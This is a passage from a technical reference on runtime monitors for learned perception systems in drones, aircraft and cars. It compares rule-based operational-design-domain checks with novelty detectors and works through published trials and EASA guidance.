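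Speed is different because a second frame adds information. If the monitor has the length of the lane markings and the time between frames, it can calculate how fast the car is moving. A sequence can also show the car leaving the domain, for instance by passing a sign at the city limits. The monitor then has to store that event, since later frames may look as ordinary as earlier ones. More frames of the street can't show that the permit has expired, though.

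### Adding another source of information

Suppose the monitor also receives the vehicle's position, *g*, from a satellite positioning receiver and tests the pair (*x*, *g*) instead of *x* alone. The total variation distance for the pair can't be smaller than for the image, because the monitor could always ignore *g*. For the Munich restriction, it is close to 1 because Munich and Nuremberg are about 150 km apart, so the monitor can tell them apart by their coordinates even if their images are indistinguishable.

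Near the boundary, the monitor still can't always determine which side the car is on. If the receiver can be off by up to 10 m in either direction, the uncertain strip is 20 m wide, and a car travelling at 108 km/h crosses it in about 0.7 seconds. With the camera alone, the monitor might be unable to determine the side for the whole drive.

The monitor also needs an accurate record of the boundary. Bougacha and colleagues found that the open database they used for runway corners was typically wrong by a few metres, and that the position of the same runway differs slightly between image sources. The choice of source can therefore determine whether an aircraft pose near the edge of the cone falls inside it.

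The additional source has to provide the missing information. Satellite positioning can show that a car is in Nuremberg, and a receiver or wheel sensor can supply its speed, but none of these can show whether the operator's permit is still valid. The monitor needs a clock and an up-to-date record of the permit to check that.

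## How can domain membership be checked directly?

A rule-based monitor checks directly whether a vehicle is inside its domain by measuring the conditions in the domain's specification and comparing them with their limits. To build one, engineers list these conditions, choose a source of evidence for each, set limits with margins for measurement error, and decide how to combine the results.

### From a written condition to a rule

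The German Aerospace Center's person detector has a domain with four attributes that a computer on the drone can check.

| Attribute | Evidence | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | Satellite positioning and a terrain map | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | Velocity reported by a flight controller | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | The drone's attitude, since the camera is fixed to it | −10° to +10° |
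| Place | Satellite positioning | Inside the geofence for the current phase of the mission |

None of this evidence comes from the detector's camera, so these checks work the same way whether an image looks ordinary or strange.

Software can partly translate a specification into rules. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta and colleagues) describes a tool in which engineers enter the domain as a tree of attributes with limits. A program then converts each limit into a trigger, which is a condition that raises an alarm. The triggers are written in RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams. Engineers still have to match each attribute by hand to the right entry in the aircraft's log.

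Even altitude is awkward to check, because the domain gives it in metres above the ground and the drone's log gives it in millimetres above sea level. If the ground is 180 m above sea level, a drone hovering at a permitted 35 m logs an altitude of 215,000, and a rule that compares this number with the domain's upper limit of 50 would raise alarms constantly. The triggers that Torens, Gupta and colleagues print have limits of 200 and 230, which are the domain's 20 and 50 m raised by 180 m, so they work only over flat ground.

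For the flight trial, Torens and colleagues instead calculated the drone's height above ground by subtracting the terrain's elevation at its position from its satellite altitude. Satellite altitude is measured from an ellipsoid, a smooth model of the Earth's shape, which in Germany differs from sea level by more than 30 m. If a terrain map measured elevation from sea level and nobody corrected for the difference, the error would be larger than the whole permitted range of heights.

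### An altitude check with measurement error

Let *h* be the drone's true height and *ĥ* = *h* + *e* the measured height. Suppose the errors from the satellite receiver and the terrain map are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1.6 m and 1.2 m. The total error *e* then has a standard deviation of √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2 m.

A drone at 19 m is outside the domain. If the monitor accepts every reading from 20 to 50 m, an error of +1 m is enough to hide the violation, and errors at least that large occur about 31% of the time. A margin *m* makes this less likely:

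accept if 20 + *m* ≤ *ĥ* ≤ 50 − *m*

With *m* = 5 m, the monitor accepts readings from 25 to 45 m. The drone at 19 m now passes only if the error is at least +6 m, or three standard deviations, which happens about 0.13% of the time. But the monitor also rejects a drone at a permitted 24 m about 69% of the time.

Torens, Gupta and colleagues use the same 25 and 45 m as warning bounds and keep 20 and 50 m as the hard limits. A warning bound gives the pilot time to react. A drone descending at 2 m/s takes 2.5 seconds to get from 25 m to 20 m.

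The calculation covers only random errors of the stated size. If the terrain map is wrong by 4 m at one spot, every reading there has the same error, and averaging more readings doesn't remove it.

### Combining the checks

The vehicle is inside its domain only if every condition holds, so each check needs a third possible result, "unknown", for when a sensor is missing or has failed. Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the learned component is not safe to use if no sensor can determine an attribute, so the monitor should treat "unknown" as "outside".

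False alarms from separate checks add up, as they do for the four image statistics.

Near a domain limit, measurement noise can make the check's result flip back and forth. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, addresses this in a camera-based system that steers an aircraft along a runway. The system's monitor chooses between neural networks that perform best in different conditions. In the paper's example, it may switch to a second network after 11:00 if the image has been too fuzzy for at least 10 seconds and that network has not been active in the last 20 seconds.

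A domain monitor should not delay an alarm like this, because a drone flying at 10 m/s travels 100 m in ten seconds. It can withdraw trust immediately and wait only before restoring it.

When the permitted speed depends on the height, the monitor has to check the two together. For such joint limits, He and Schumann can use ellipses or parallelograms as well as straight thresholds.

### The drone trial

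In October 2022, Torens and colleagues flew a six-rotor drone twelve times over the same waypoints at Cochstedt, changing the height, speed and camera angle between flights. There were puppets on the ground for every flight but the first.

| Flight | Height | Speed | Camera | Inside the detector's domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Yes |
| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m on the last leg | 5 m/s | Straight down | Yes, but at the lower limit |
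| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | No, too fast |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | No, too high |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | No, too low |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45° forward or backward | No, too much tilt |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | No, too low and too fast |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down, tape on the lens | Yes |

All the planned heights, speeds and angles were within the aircraft's wider limits. Flight 3 shows why margins matter, because a drone at exactly 20 m would produce readings on both sides of the limit.

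The flights produced 6,993 images. The team selected 587 at random and marked the 684 people in them by hand. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true box by at least 50%, the usual threshold. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of people it finds.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
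| Only those inside the detector's domain | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The detector missed about half of the people overall but only about one in eight inside its domain. This is good evidence that conditions outside the domain were harder for it.

However, the size of the improvement depends on the mix of flights. Half the flights were designed to break at least one limit, most of them by a wide margin. A trial with fewer such flights would probably have shown a smaller improvement from the same monitor. It's also impossible to tell from the two averages which limit mattered most, or whether a maximum height of 60 m would have worked as well as 50 m. With a recall of 0.87, the detector still missed 13% of people in the conditions it was designed for.

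In the team's software, a safety switch treats a detection as trustworthy only if the domain monitor accepts the situation and a novelty detector accepts the image. The operator sees the video with the results drawn on it. The team had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot, so the trial tested whether filtering improves the detections, not whether it leads to a safe landing.

### The high flight and the taped lens

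The flight at 80 m was outside the domain because of its height alone. A person covers about a quarter as many pixels from 80 m as from 40 m, so the detector has much less detail to use. The altitude rule flags the flight without using the image.

On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. The drone stayed within the limits on height, speed and angle, flying at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, but the images were badly blurred.

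Brightness, saturation and entropy were about the same as on the other flights. Only the amount of edges, an image statistic that can serve as a novelty score, revealed the blur. Its highest value with the tape was 0.01 and its lowest value in the comparison images was 0.1, so any threshold between the two would have separated the blurred images from the comparison images perfectly. However, Torens and colleagues tested only this kind of blur.

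The engineers could add "the lens is clear" to the written domain. The taped flight would then be outside it, and they could use the amount of edges as evidence for whether the new condition holds. But this only works for faults that someone has thought to list, and even a listed fault can be hard to define. He and Schumann simulated a patch of dirt on the lens of their taxiing aircraft and found that its effect depended heavily on its position. One of their two networks performed very well with dirt in most positions but failed in a few. The other performed worse overall but was less sensitive to the dirt's position.

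### Attributes without a sensor

The aircraft's domain at Cochstedt also requires daylight and good weather, but none of the four rules checks either. "Good weather" is too vague for a rule. Someone has to decide how much rain, wind or haze is acceptable and find a way to measure it.

One solution is to replace the vague term with something measurable. In their poster *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta give the example of limiting operation to between 10 am and 2 pm, which can be checked with only a clock. The time of day is a proxy for good light, though, and it can be quite dark at noon during a thunderstorm.

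Another option is to define a term such as "light rain" by measurements. Torens, Gupta and colleagues quote a rule from an earlier specification language that counts rain as light when both the droplet size and the rain rate are below set values. The rule is precise, but the vehicle needs instruments that measure both. They suggest that a monitor may have to get its weather information from an outside service, which may miss a shower over one street. They also note that a domain definition can easily include cobblestones even if no sensor on board can distinguish them from concrete.

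Some conditions are never written into the specification, so a rule-based monitor can't check them. Cheng and colleagues observe in their tutorial that developers of complex systems often formalise only part of the domain and leave the rest implicit in the data they collected. Dario and colleagues add that developers often choose machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions.

### Recognising attributes with vision-language models

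A camera can provide evidence of attributes such as snow, roadworks or faded lane markings if a program can recognise them. Training a separate classifier for each one takes a lot of work. A vision-language model, which gives text answers to written questions about an image, might recognise them all without further training.

In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested this on 232 attributes, with ten images of each. They chose images that showed the attribute clearly, mostly in daytime. They measured recall, which here means the share of images for which the model named the intended attribute.

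| Model | All attributes | Weather | Road markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. When GPT-4o received all 232 attributes in one list, its recall was 0.40. Splitting the task into five prompts, including one for weather and one for signs, raised recall to 0.59, and adding definitions and reasoning steps raised it to 0.73. Asking the model to identify the type of road first, and then only the attributes that fit that type, reduced recall to 0.22, because mistakes about the road type carried over to the later answers.

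Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 0.73 too low for an onboard vehicle sensor but useful for checking a route in advance, when a person can review the results. The best prompt is also slow and expensive because it uses more than 24,000 tokens (pieces of text) and five copies of the image for each frame. The models tested were no longer the newest when the paper appeared in May 2026, and current ones would probably do better.

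Recall also doesn't account for false alarms. Each image had only one label, so the test could not be used to check whether the other attributes the model named were present. On a second dataset, which had fewer and more common attributes and marked object positions, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.82, meaning about one in six of its reports was wrong. A car that stopped for every such error in dense traffic would create a new hazard.

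Weather recognition is uneven even with only three categories. *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on short clips from roadside cameras. With detailed prompts, it recognised 100% of snowy scenes and 95% of clear ones, but only 71% of rainy ones. If a domain excludes rain, and the weather is rainy 10% of the time and clear the rest, the model would be right about 93% of the time overall but misclassify nearly three in ten rainy scenes.

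In the same study, the model recognised only 14% of the scenes with a risk of ice when it had detailed prompts and video alone, because ice can look like a wet road. When it also had sensor readings of temperature, dew point and humidity, it recognised all of them. With a simpler prompt, adding these readings reduced recognition from 76% to 14%. A developer would therefore have to test the sensor data and the prompt together.

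Classifiers trained for a single task can be more accurate. According to *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025), Khan and Ahmed trained one classifier to recognise clear weather, light snow and heavy snow on Wyoming roads, and another to recognise dry, snowy and wet or slushy surfaces. Both were right on at least 97% of the validation images. Accuracy was 95.3% on images from 300 cameras that were new to the model.

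### When the attribute classifier meets a novel input

The change of cameras in Wyoming reduced accuracy only slightly, but it points to a general problem. A learned attribute classifier has its own training distribution and model scope, like the detector it is meant to protect. Let *q*(*x*) be the weather label the classifier assigns to image *x*. The rule "accept if *q*(*x*) = clear" is exact, but it checks the label instead of the weather.

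Suppose a car enters a dust storm, but its weather classifier can only report "clear", "rainy" or "snowy", none of which is correct. If it reports "snowy", the monitor raises an alarm for the wrong reason. If it reports "clear", the monitor accepts a situation that may be outside the domain. Tape on the lens could also make a fine day look like fog, causing the monitor to reject a situation that is inside the domain.

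A novelty detector could check the classifier's inputs, but it would have the weaknesses described earlier. If the attribute classifier and the person detector both rely on one camera, the same fault can mislead both. It is safer to get some of the evidence from a different kind of sensor, such as a thermometer, which isn't affected by tape on the camera.

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) give similar advice in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* for a monitor of a camera-based network. They suggest that the monitor use the weather and the time of day, and perhaps avoid both the camera's images and the network's output. If it avoids the images, its weather data must come from another source.

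### Monitors learned from simulation

The rules so far start from limits that people have written. When engineers do not know which conditions cause trouble, they can use a simulator to find out. Torfah and colleagues did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. A controller uses the estimate to steer the aircraft.

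A program represented the possible surroundings by varying the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position across 500 simulations. Each simulation tested whether the aircraft met the safety requirement of getting within 2.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and staying there.

The next step was to turn these recordings into training examples for the monitor. Each example contains only signals that an aircraft could reliably observe in service, even though the simulator provides much more information. An example's label is "safe" if, after a five-step gap, the requirement holds in at least eight of the next ten time steps. The gap makes the monitor predict a failure early enough for someone to take over.

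Finally, an algorithm fitted a decision tree to these examples. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the signals. Torfah and colleagues penalised missed failures more heavily than false alarms. They caution that a compact tree may be too simple to capture what determines a system's safety.

The first monitor used the weather, time of day and starting position. It raised alarms mainly in clear weather between noon and 6 pm, when the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors. It raised far fewer alarms under heavy afternoon cloud, when there was no shadow.

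In many simulations, the aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it. Long black skid marks covered the centreline there, but the monitor had no signal for them, so it could receive the same signals in two runs that ended differently. After the team added skid marks as a signal, the new monitor switched to the safe controller once the aircraft had spent ten time steps on a stretch with skid marks, and switched back afterwards.

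The simulator supplied the skid-mark signal. A real aircraft would need a way to detect the marks, possibly with another camera and another learned classifier. The results also come from the same simulator that produced the training examples, so they don't show how well the monitor would work on a real runway.

Torfah and Seshia develop this approach in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (2022) and test it on a driving example. Their monitor uses a sequence of observable signals to predict whether the system is about to leave its domain. They improve the monitor by looking for cases where it is wrong (counterexamples) and learning from them.

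Here, "domain" means the conditions under which using the learned component does not endanger the system's safety. This set has to be discovered rather than specified by people. It resembles model scope, but it consists of situations instead of inputs and depends on the whole system. For example, a wrong estimate from TaxiNet does no harm if the controller still keeps the aircraft near the centreline.

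Either kind of domain can include situations that the other excludes. If the written domain permits afternoon taxiing in clear weather, the TaxiNet monitor's alarms about shadows are useful warnings but don't mean the aircraft has left that domain. A simulated car drives just as safely after its permit expires at midnight, so a monitor trained on collisions would never learn to stop it then.

Later work on learned monitors gives the system more choices than continuing or handing over. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to choose the safest of several learned controllers for the current conditions, or a fail-safe controller if none can be trusted. They describe the conditions by a list of numbers *ξ*, such as rain intensity and time of day, and estimate the risk of each controller *c* as

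Pr(violation | *c*, *ξ*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*θ*_cᵀ*ξ*))

where the weights *θ*_c come from trial runs in simulation. For example, controller A might have a risk of 0.2% on a dry road and 27% in heavy rain, while controller B has 1.8% and 4.7%. The monitor would choose A when it is dry and B in heavy rain. If the designers allowed a risk of at most 3%, it would use the fail-safe controller in heavy rain instead.

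If rain intensity enters this formula as a single number, the risk can only rise or fall steadily as rain increases. The formula can't represent a controller that works in drizzle and in downpours but fails in between, unless the designers add a term for that case. The monitor also needs a sensor or a classifier that measures the rain correctly.

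## How well does a novelty detector do the work of a domain monitor?

Checking a domain directly requires a sensor or classifier for every condition, and someone has to write and test each rule, whereas a novelty detector needs only the training data. Hodge and colleagues assign the detection of domain exits to out-of-distribution detection, which would save much effort if it worked. The landing experiments by Dario and colleagues offer a direct test because they ran a domain monitor and a novelty detector on the same images.

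### Three monitors on the same runway images

The runway detector is YOLOv5-n, a small network chosen because it can run on board in real time. Dario and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained copy on 6,410 images of 22 runways and kept images of five other runways for validation. They split the data by runway because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of training images in the validation set.

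Each of the 2,212 test images shows one of 79 additional runways. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, meaning it missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it.

Each monitor accepts or rejects every image. The domain monitor compares the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the landing cone. The novelty detector checks four image statistics, and the model-scope monitor checks the network's internal features. Dario and colleagues score them with three quantities, all shares of the whole test set:

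- **Safety gain:** the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- **Residual hazard:** the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- **Availability cost:** the network is right and the monitor rejects the image.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
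| Novelty | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain + novelty | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Domain + model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Novelty + model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The last column is this reference's own calculation, the residual hazard divided by the share of images accepted.

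Together the monitors catch almost half of the network's errors, but they also reject 40.8% of all images. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accept, compared with 20.2% when nothing is filtered. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have cut the residual hazard to about 12.0%, so only 1.5 points of the 9.7-point reduction come from the monitors' choice of which images to reject.

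Dario and colleagues observe that the combined safety gains nearly match the sum of the separate ones and take this as a sign that the monitors complement one another, but it is weak evidence. The separate gains add up to 12.7%, and all three monitors together achieve 9.7%, or about 76% of the sum. Three monitors that rejected images at random and independently, at the same rates, would achieve about 85% of the sum of their separate gains.

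These metrics are also a little unfair to the domain monitor. They count every image outside the cone that the network happened to get right as lost availability, and about a fifth of the test images are outside the cone. On a normal approach the aircraft would stay inside it, so a geometric check would barely reduce availability.

### How often the two alarms coincide

Dario and colleagues don't report how often the domain monitor and the novelty detector reject the same image, but their figures are enough to work it out. This calculation, too, is this reference's own. The share of images a monitor rejects is its safety gain plus its availability cost:

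- domain monitor: 0.046 + 0.159 = 0.205
- novelty detector: 0.041 + 0.150 = 0.191
- either one: 0.074 + 0.275 = 0.349

Adding the two separate shares counts the images that both reject twice, so

rejected by both = 0.205 + 0.191 − 0.349 = 0.047

The novelty detector therefore flags 0.047 / 0.205, or about 23%, of the images outside the landing cone. It flags 19% of all images and 18% of those inside the cone. (Because the published figures are rounded, the 23% could be anything from about 21% to 25%.)

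About 453 images were outside the cone, and the novelty detector accepted about 349 of them. As a domain monitor, it would have a miss rate of 77% and a false alarm rate of 18%. These rates add up to 95%, compared with 100% for an alarm that went off at random.

The result has two limits. The detector is about as simple as a novelty detector can be. Dario and colleagues chose it to illustrate the principle, and they note that more complex methods exist. The domain check covers only geometry, because the dataset doesn't record weather or lighting. Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges should change little when an approach becomes slightly too steep, so this is nearly the worst case for the detector. The result therefore shows only that the two alarms can be almost unrelated.

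Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example of where they cut off each end of a statistic's range. With that setting, four statistics could reject at most 8% of images like those in training, but the detector rejected 18% of the images inside the cone. These false alarms probably occurred because the test runways have different surroundings. The written domain doesn't restrict the landscape, so a new airport can set off the alarm while the aircraft is still in its domain.

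### Fog and camera noise

For a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three strengths. They left the record of the aircraft's position and attitude unchanged, so the geometric check gives exactly the same answers as before. A selection of the results shows how differently the novelty detector responds:

| Images | Network wrong | Novelty detector rejects | Rejected although the network is right |
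|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 19.1% | 15.0% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 78.6% | 58.7% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 66.6% |
| Mild random noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 67.9% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |

Every foggy image is outside the written domain, but the geometric check accepts four in five of them because fog can't affect any of its inputs. The novelty detector does much better in medium and heavy fog, though it misses most images in light fog.

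The network is fairly accurate in fog and is right on 71% of images even at the heaviest setting. By the metrics above, two thirds of the images in heavy fog are therefore wrongly rejected. But an engineer enforcing the written domain would want every image in heavy fog rejected, including those the network gets right.

Mild noise has the opposite effect. A noisy image taken inside the cone is still inside the domain, but the detector rejects almost all noisy images, including many that the network gets right (it is right on about 68% of the noisy images). As a domain monitor, the detector would forbid nearly every permitted approach made with a noisy camera. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for abnormal data because these corruptions are rare in practice. That is reasonable for a sudden fault, but less so for a camera that becomes slightly noisy with age.

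Medium frosted blur goes unnoticed. The network's error rate almost doubles, yet the detector rejects about as many images as when nothing is wrong.

### Night, rain and another country

A more capable detector might do better on conditions that visibly change the scene. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested this with street scenes. They fitted a normalizing flow, a type of density model, to features that large pretrained vision models extracted from familiar images.

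The familiar images came mainly from Cityscapes, which shows mostly German streets. For the weather tests, Keser and colleagues used real scenes from the ACDC dataset and added its clear-weather images to the familiar set, so the detector couldn't succeed just by recognising which dataset an image came from. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each detector missed when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

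| Source of the features | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 8% | 2% | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 4% | 23% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 35% | 27% | 58% | 34% | 7% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 46% | 31% | 58% | 28% | 0% |

These results are far better than those on the runway images. For a domain limited to daylight, a detector that misses 2% of night scenes could be a useful backup to a clock. Rain is harder to detect. The Grounding DINO detector caught all the images with artificial raindrops on the lens but missed about a third of the real rainy scenes, in which the lens was clear. Those scenes are still outside any domain that excludes rain, so a domain monitor should have caught them.

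The perfect scores for India should be interpreted more cautiously. Those images come from a separate dataset that contributed nothing to the familiar set, so the detectors may have responded to the camera or the image processing as much as to the country. Telling India from Germany is also much easier than telling Nuremberg from Munich.

Common detectors built on the perception network did badly even on visible weather. Keser and colleagues tried seven of them on a street-scene network trained on Cityscapes. The energy score had an AUROC of 0.49 with dense artificial fog and 0.50 with artificial rain, and a nearest-neighbour score had 0.57 and 0.42. GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, reached 0.98 and 0.99. A developer choosing by general reputation could have picked any of these detectors.

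The best detector also flagged 84% of the images from Lost and Found, the dataset of obstacles on German streets. Flagging these images is correct for a novelty detector, but a domain monitor that did so would raise false alarms on permitted streets. Making the detector more sensitive to novelty can therefore reduce misses but increase false alarms about the domain.

Some driving systems apply novelty detection to motion instead of images. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) tests a detector that monitors a model for predicting where other road users will go. The test data included two cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, as well as rain, sleet and snow. The detector uses the first half of an already observed path to predict the second half, and its score is the size of the gradient of the prediction error. It reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared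 with 0.51 to 0.57 for earlier methods. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar scenes would miss about 81% of unfamiliar ones.

In another test, De Vita and colleagues removed all paths faster than a set speed from the training data and then tried to detect them as novel, with an AUROC of 0.79. They had identified the fast paths by dividing the distance between successive positions by the time between them. A domain monitor with a speed limit could do the same calculation without a novelty score.

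### Training a detector for particular conditions

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, argue that general novelty detectors may flag a clean picture of a new scene and miss a degraded picture of a familiar one. They made their own detector ignore content by training it to produce similar features for different images degraded in the same way, for instance by blur or compression. It scores each image by how far the image's features are from the average features of clean images.

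They then tested the detector on real heavy snow, dense fog and heavy rain in three driving datasets. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 across seven tests. Adding artificial weather to the training raised the AUROC in every test, to between 0.72 and 0.97.

That improvement came from training the detector on examples of the kinds of conditions it was meant to detect. A detector trained on artificial snow, fog and rain is close to being a weather classifier, which is one part of a domain monitor. Becker and colleagues also kept only conditions with strong visible effects, because light weather made the boundary between normal and abnormal ambiguous, but a written domain definition has to specify where that boundary lies.

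### Running both monitors

The fog and noise results are better evidence than the summed safety gains that the monitors complement each other. A geometric check catches a steep approach in perfect visibility, and a novelty detector can catch a defocused lens and some weather that the aircraft has no instrument to detect.

Dario and colleagues run the monitors in series, with the domain monitor first, the novelty detector second and the model-scope monitor last. The model-scope monitor has to run after the network anyway, but the results on corrupted images also support this order. With the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of those errors, probably because the noise also disrupts the features it uses, but the novelty detector had already rejected all of them.

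Comparing six numbers with their limits takes almost no computing time, but a novelty detector can take a lot. Keser and colleagues found that, on a data-centre graphics card, the feature extractor that did best overall processed about 16 full-resolution images per second and the fastest one processed about 64. They suggest checking only every few frames or using smaller images. De Vita and colleagues' score takes 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute, but it works on positions, which are much smaller inputs.

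Lost availability is the bigger problem. The domain monitor and the novelty detector together reject 34.9% of the unaltered runway images, including 27.5% on which the network was right. Even if the aircraft never left the cone, the novelty detector would still reject about 18%. Dario and colleagues conclude that this availability is too low for a safety-critical system. A stricter threshold for raising the alarm would reject fewer unaltered images, but it would also accept more foggy ones.

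### Why the alarms call for different responses

Hodge and colleagues want developers to decide before deployment what the system will do after each alert, but Ferreira and colleagues found that most monitoring research stops at raising the alert. The choice of response depends on which condition has failed.

Nobody has shown that a vehicle's system is safe outside its domain, even if the model still seems to work there. Ünal and colleagues describe two responses for automated driving. The system can refuse to engage, or it can promptly begin a fallback such as a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which might mean pulling over and stopping. The system can also return to its domain. If an aircraft's landing approach is slightly too steep, the pilot can correct the path or go around.

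An isolated novel input may need a much milder response. Becker and colleagues suggest taking another image, processing it differently or switching to another model. Ferreira and colleagues add backup sensors and programs that remove noise or haze. These remedies suit a degraded image, but they don't help with an unfamiliar object. If the model never learned about overturned trucks, a clearer image of one will still be unfamiliar. The car should slow down or stop when it meets such an object, without waiting for a better estimate. Handing control to a human is risky if there are only seconds to react, and emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway.

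Confusing a novelty alarm with a domain alarm can lead to the wrong remedy. A system that treats fog as only an image problem may remove the haze, get a confident detection and continue an approach it isn't approved to make. If it treats a dirty lens as an exit from its approved domain, it may abandon a permitted landing when a second camera would have been enough.

A model's accuracy under new conditions is also an unsafe guide to how the system should respond. In the simulated driving tests of *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), moving from dry weather to rain reduced accuracy by only about 7%, while models trained at night lost 67% by day. A domain that excludes rain still excludes it, despite the small loss. If the domain permits daylight, the night-trained model needs new training data rather than a narrower reading of its domain.

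Both monitors reject 4.7% of the runway images. If the system runs the domain monitor first and stops checking when it rejects a situation, it will report these images only as domain exits. A pilot who corrects a steep approach might then learn of a defocused camera only after returning to the cone, with less time to respond. Running the novelty detector even after a domain rejection would reveal both problems at once.

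## Could the domain be defined by the training data?

Running a domain monitor alongside a novelty detector reduces availability, partly because the two check against different sets. A developer could try to remove the difference by defining the domain as the conditions the training data cover. The same calculation could then be used to check both whether an input is out of distribution and whether the situation is out of domain.

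Defining the domain by the training data has several advantages. A computer can check whether an input belongs to the domain without anyone interpreting a term such as "good weather". Recorded data also contain dependencies that experts find hard to write down. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* and give the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on weather and visibility. Developers can only show that a model works where they have data to test it, so defining the domain by the data keeps them from claiming more than the evidence supports. Finally, inferring that an input is in the domain because a novelty detector raises no alarm requires the training distribution to cover the domain and nothing else, which is true by definition under this proposal.

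If developers fit the domain's boundary to the training images, the domain becomes the set *D*′ that a novelty detector happens to accept. More careful versions of this approach fit the boundary to operating parameters recorded alongside the images, such as altitude and speed.

### Range and distribution in EASA's definition

EASA partly defines the domain this way, because its definition covers the "range and distribution" of each operating parameter. For altitude, the range might be 20 to 50 m, and the distribution is how often each altitude occurs. Under Objective EXP-05, developers should build in a way to monitor whether inputs stay within the domain, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution".

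A monitor can check whether a single reading is in range, but it needs many readings to compare distributions. Suppose the specified altitudes are spread evenly from 20 to 50 m, and a drone hovers at 35 m for ten minutes. Every reading is in range. EASA suggests several tests for comparing distributions, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. Here the gap is 0.5, and with 100 independent readings a gap of 0.14 is enough to reject a match at the usual 5% level. The test correctly detects a different distribution, even though nothing is wrong with the flight.

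The distribution requirement makes more sense for a whole fleet over several months. EASA's concept paper provides for this in its continuous safety assessment, where developers examine recorded flights for drift from their original assumptions. It also lists the detection of out-of-distribution inputs as a requirement separate from domain monitoring. The paper suggests no method of compliance for EXP-05, so developers have to decide how many readings to collect before comparing distributions.

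According to a comparison by Christensen and colleagues, the proposed third issue of the concept paper renumbers the objectives but keeps one on defining the component's domain. EASA's plan for binding rules is based on the second issue, so its wording still matters. In the second issue, EASA leaves the choice of parameters to industry standards and expects a joint working group of SAE and EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, to help refine the data requirements.

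### Sorting data by its relation to the domain

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai et al., 2023) describes the domain by the kinds of data a component can encounter. EASA's glossary defines the same categories. The examples below apply them to the drone's person detector, assuming most training flights were at 30 to 40 m and 3 to 7 m/s.

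| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain and in none of the special categories below | 35 m, 5 m/s |
| Edge case | One parameter has a rare value | 49 m, 5 m/s |
| Corner case | At least two parameters have rare values | 49 m, 9.5 m/s |
| Outlier | At least one parameter is out of range | 80 m, 5 m/s |
| Inlier | A data error makes a value appear to be inside the domain | A flight at 45 feet (14 m), logged as 45 m |
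| Novelty | Every listed parameter is in range, but a missing parameter should have excluded the case | 40 m, 5 m/s, tape on the lens |

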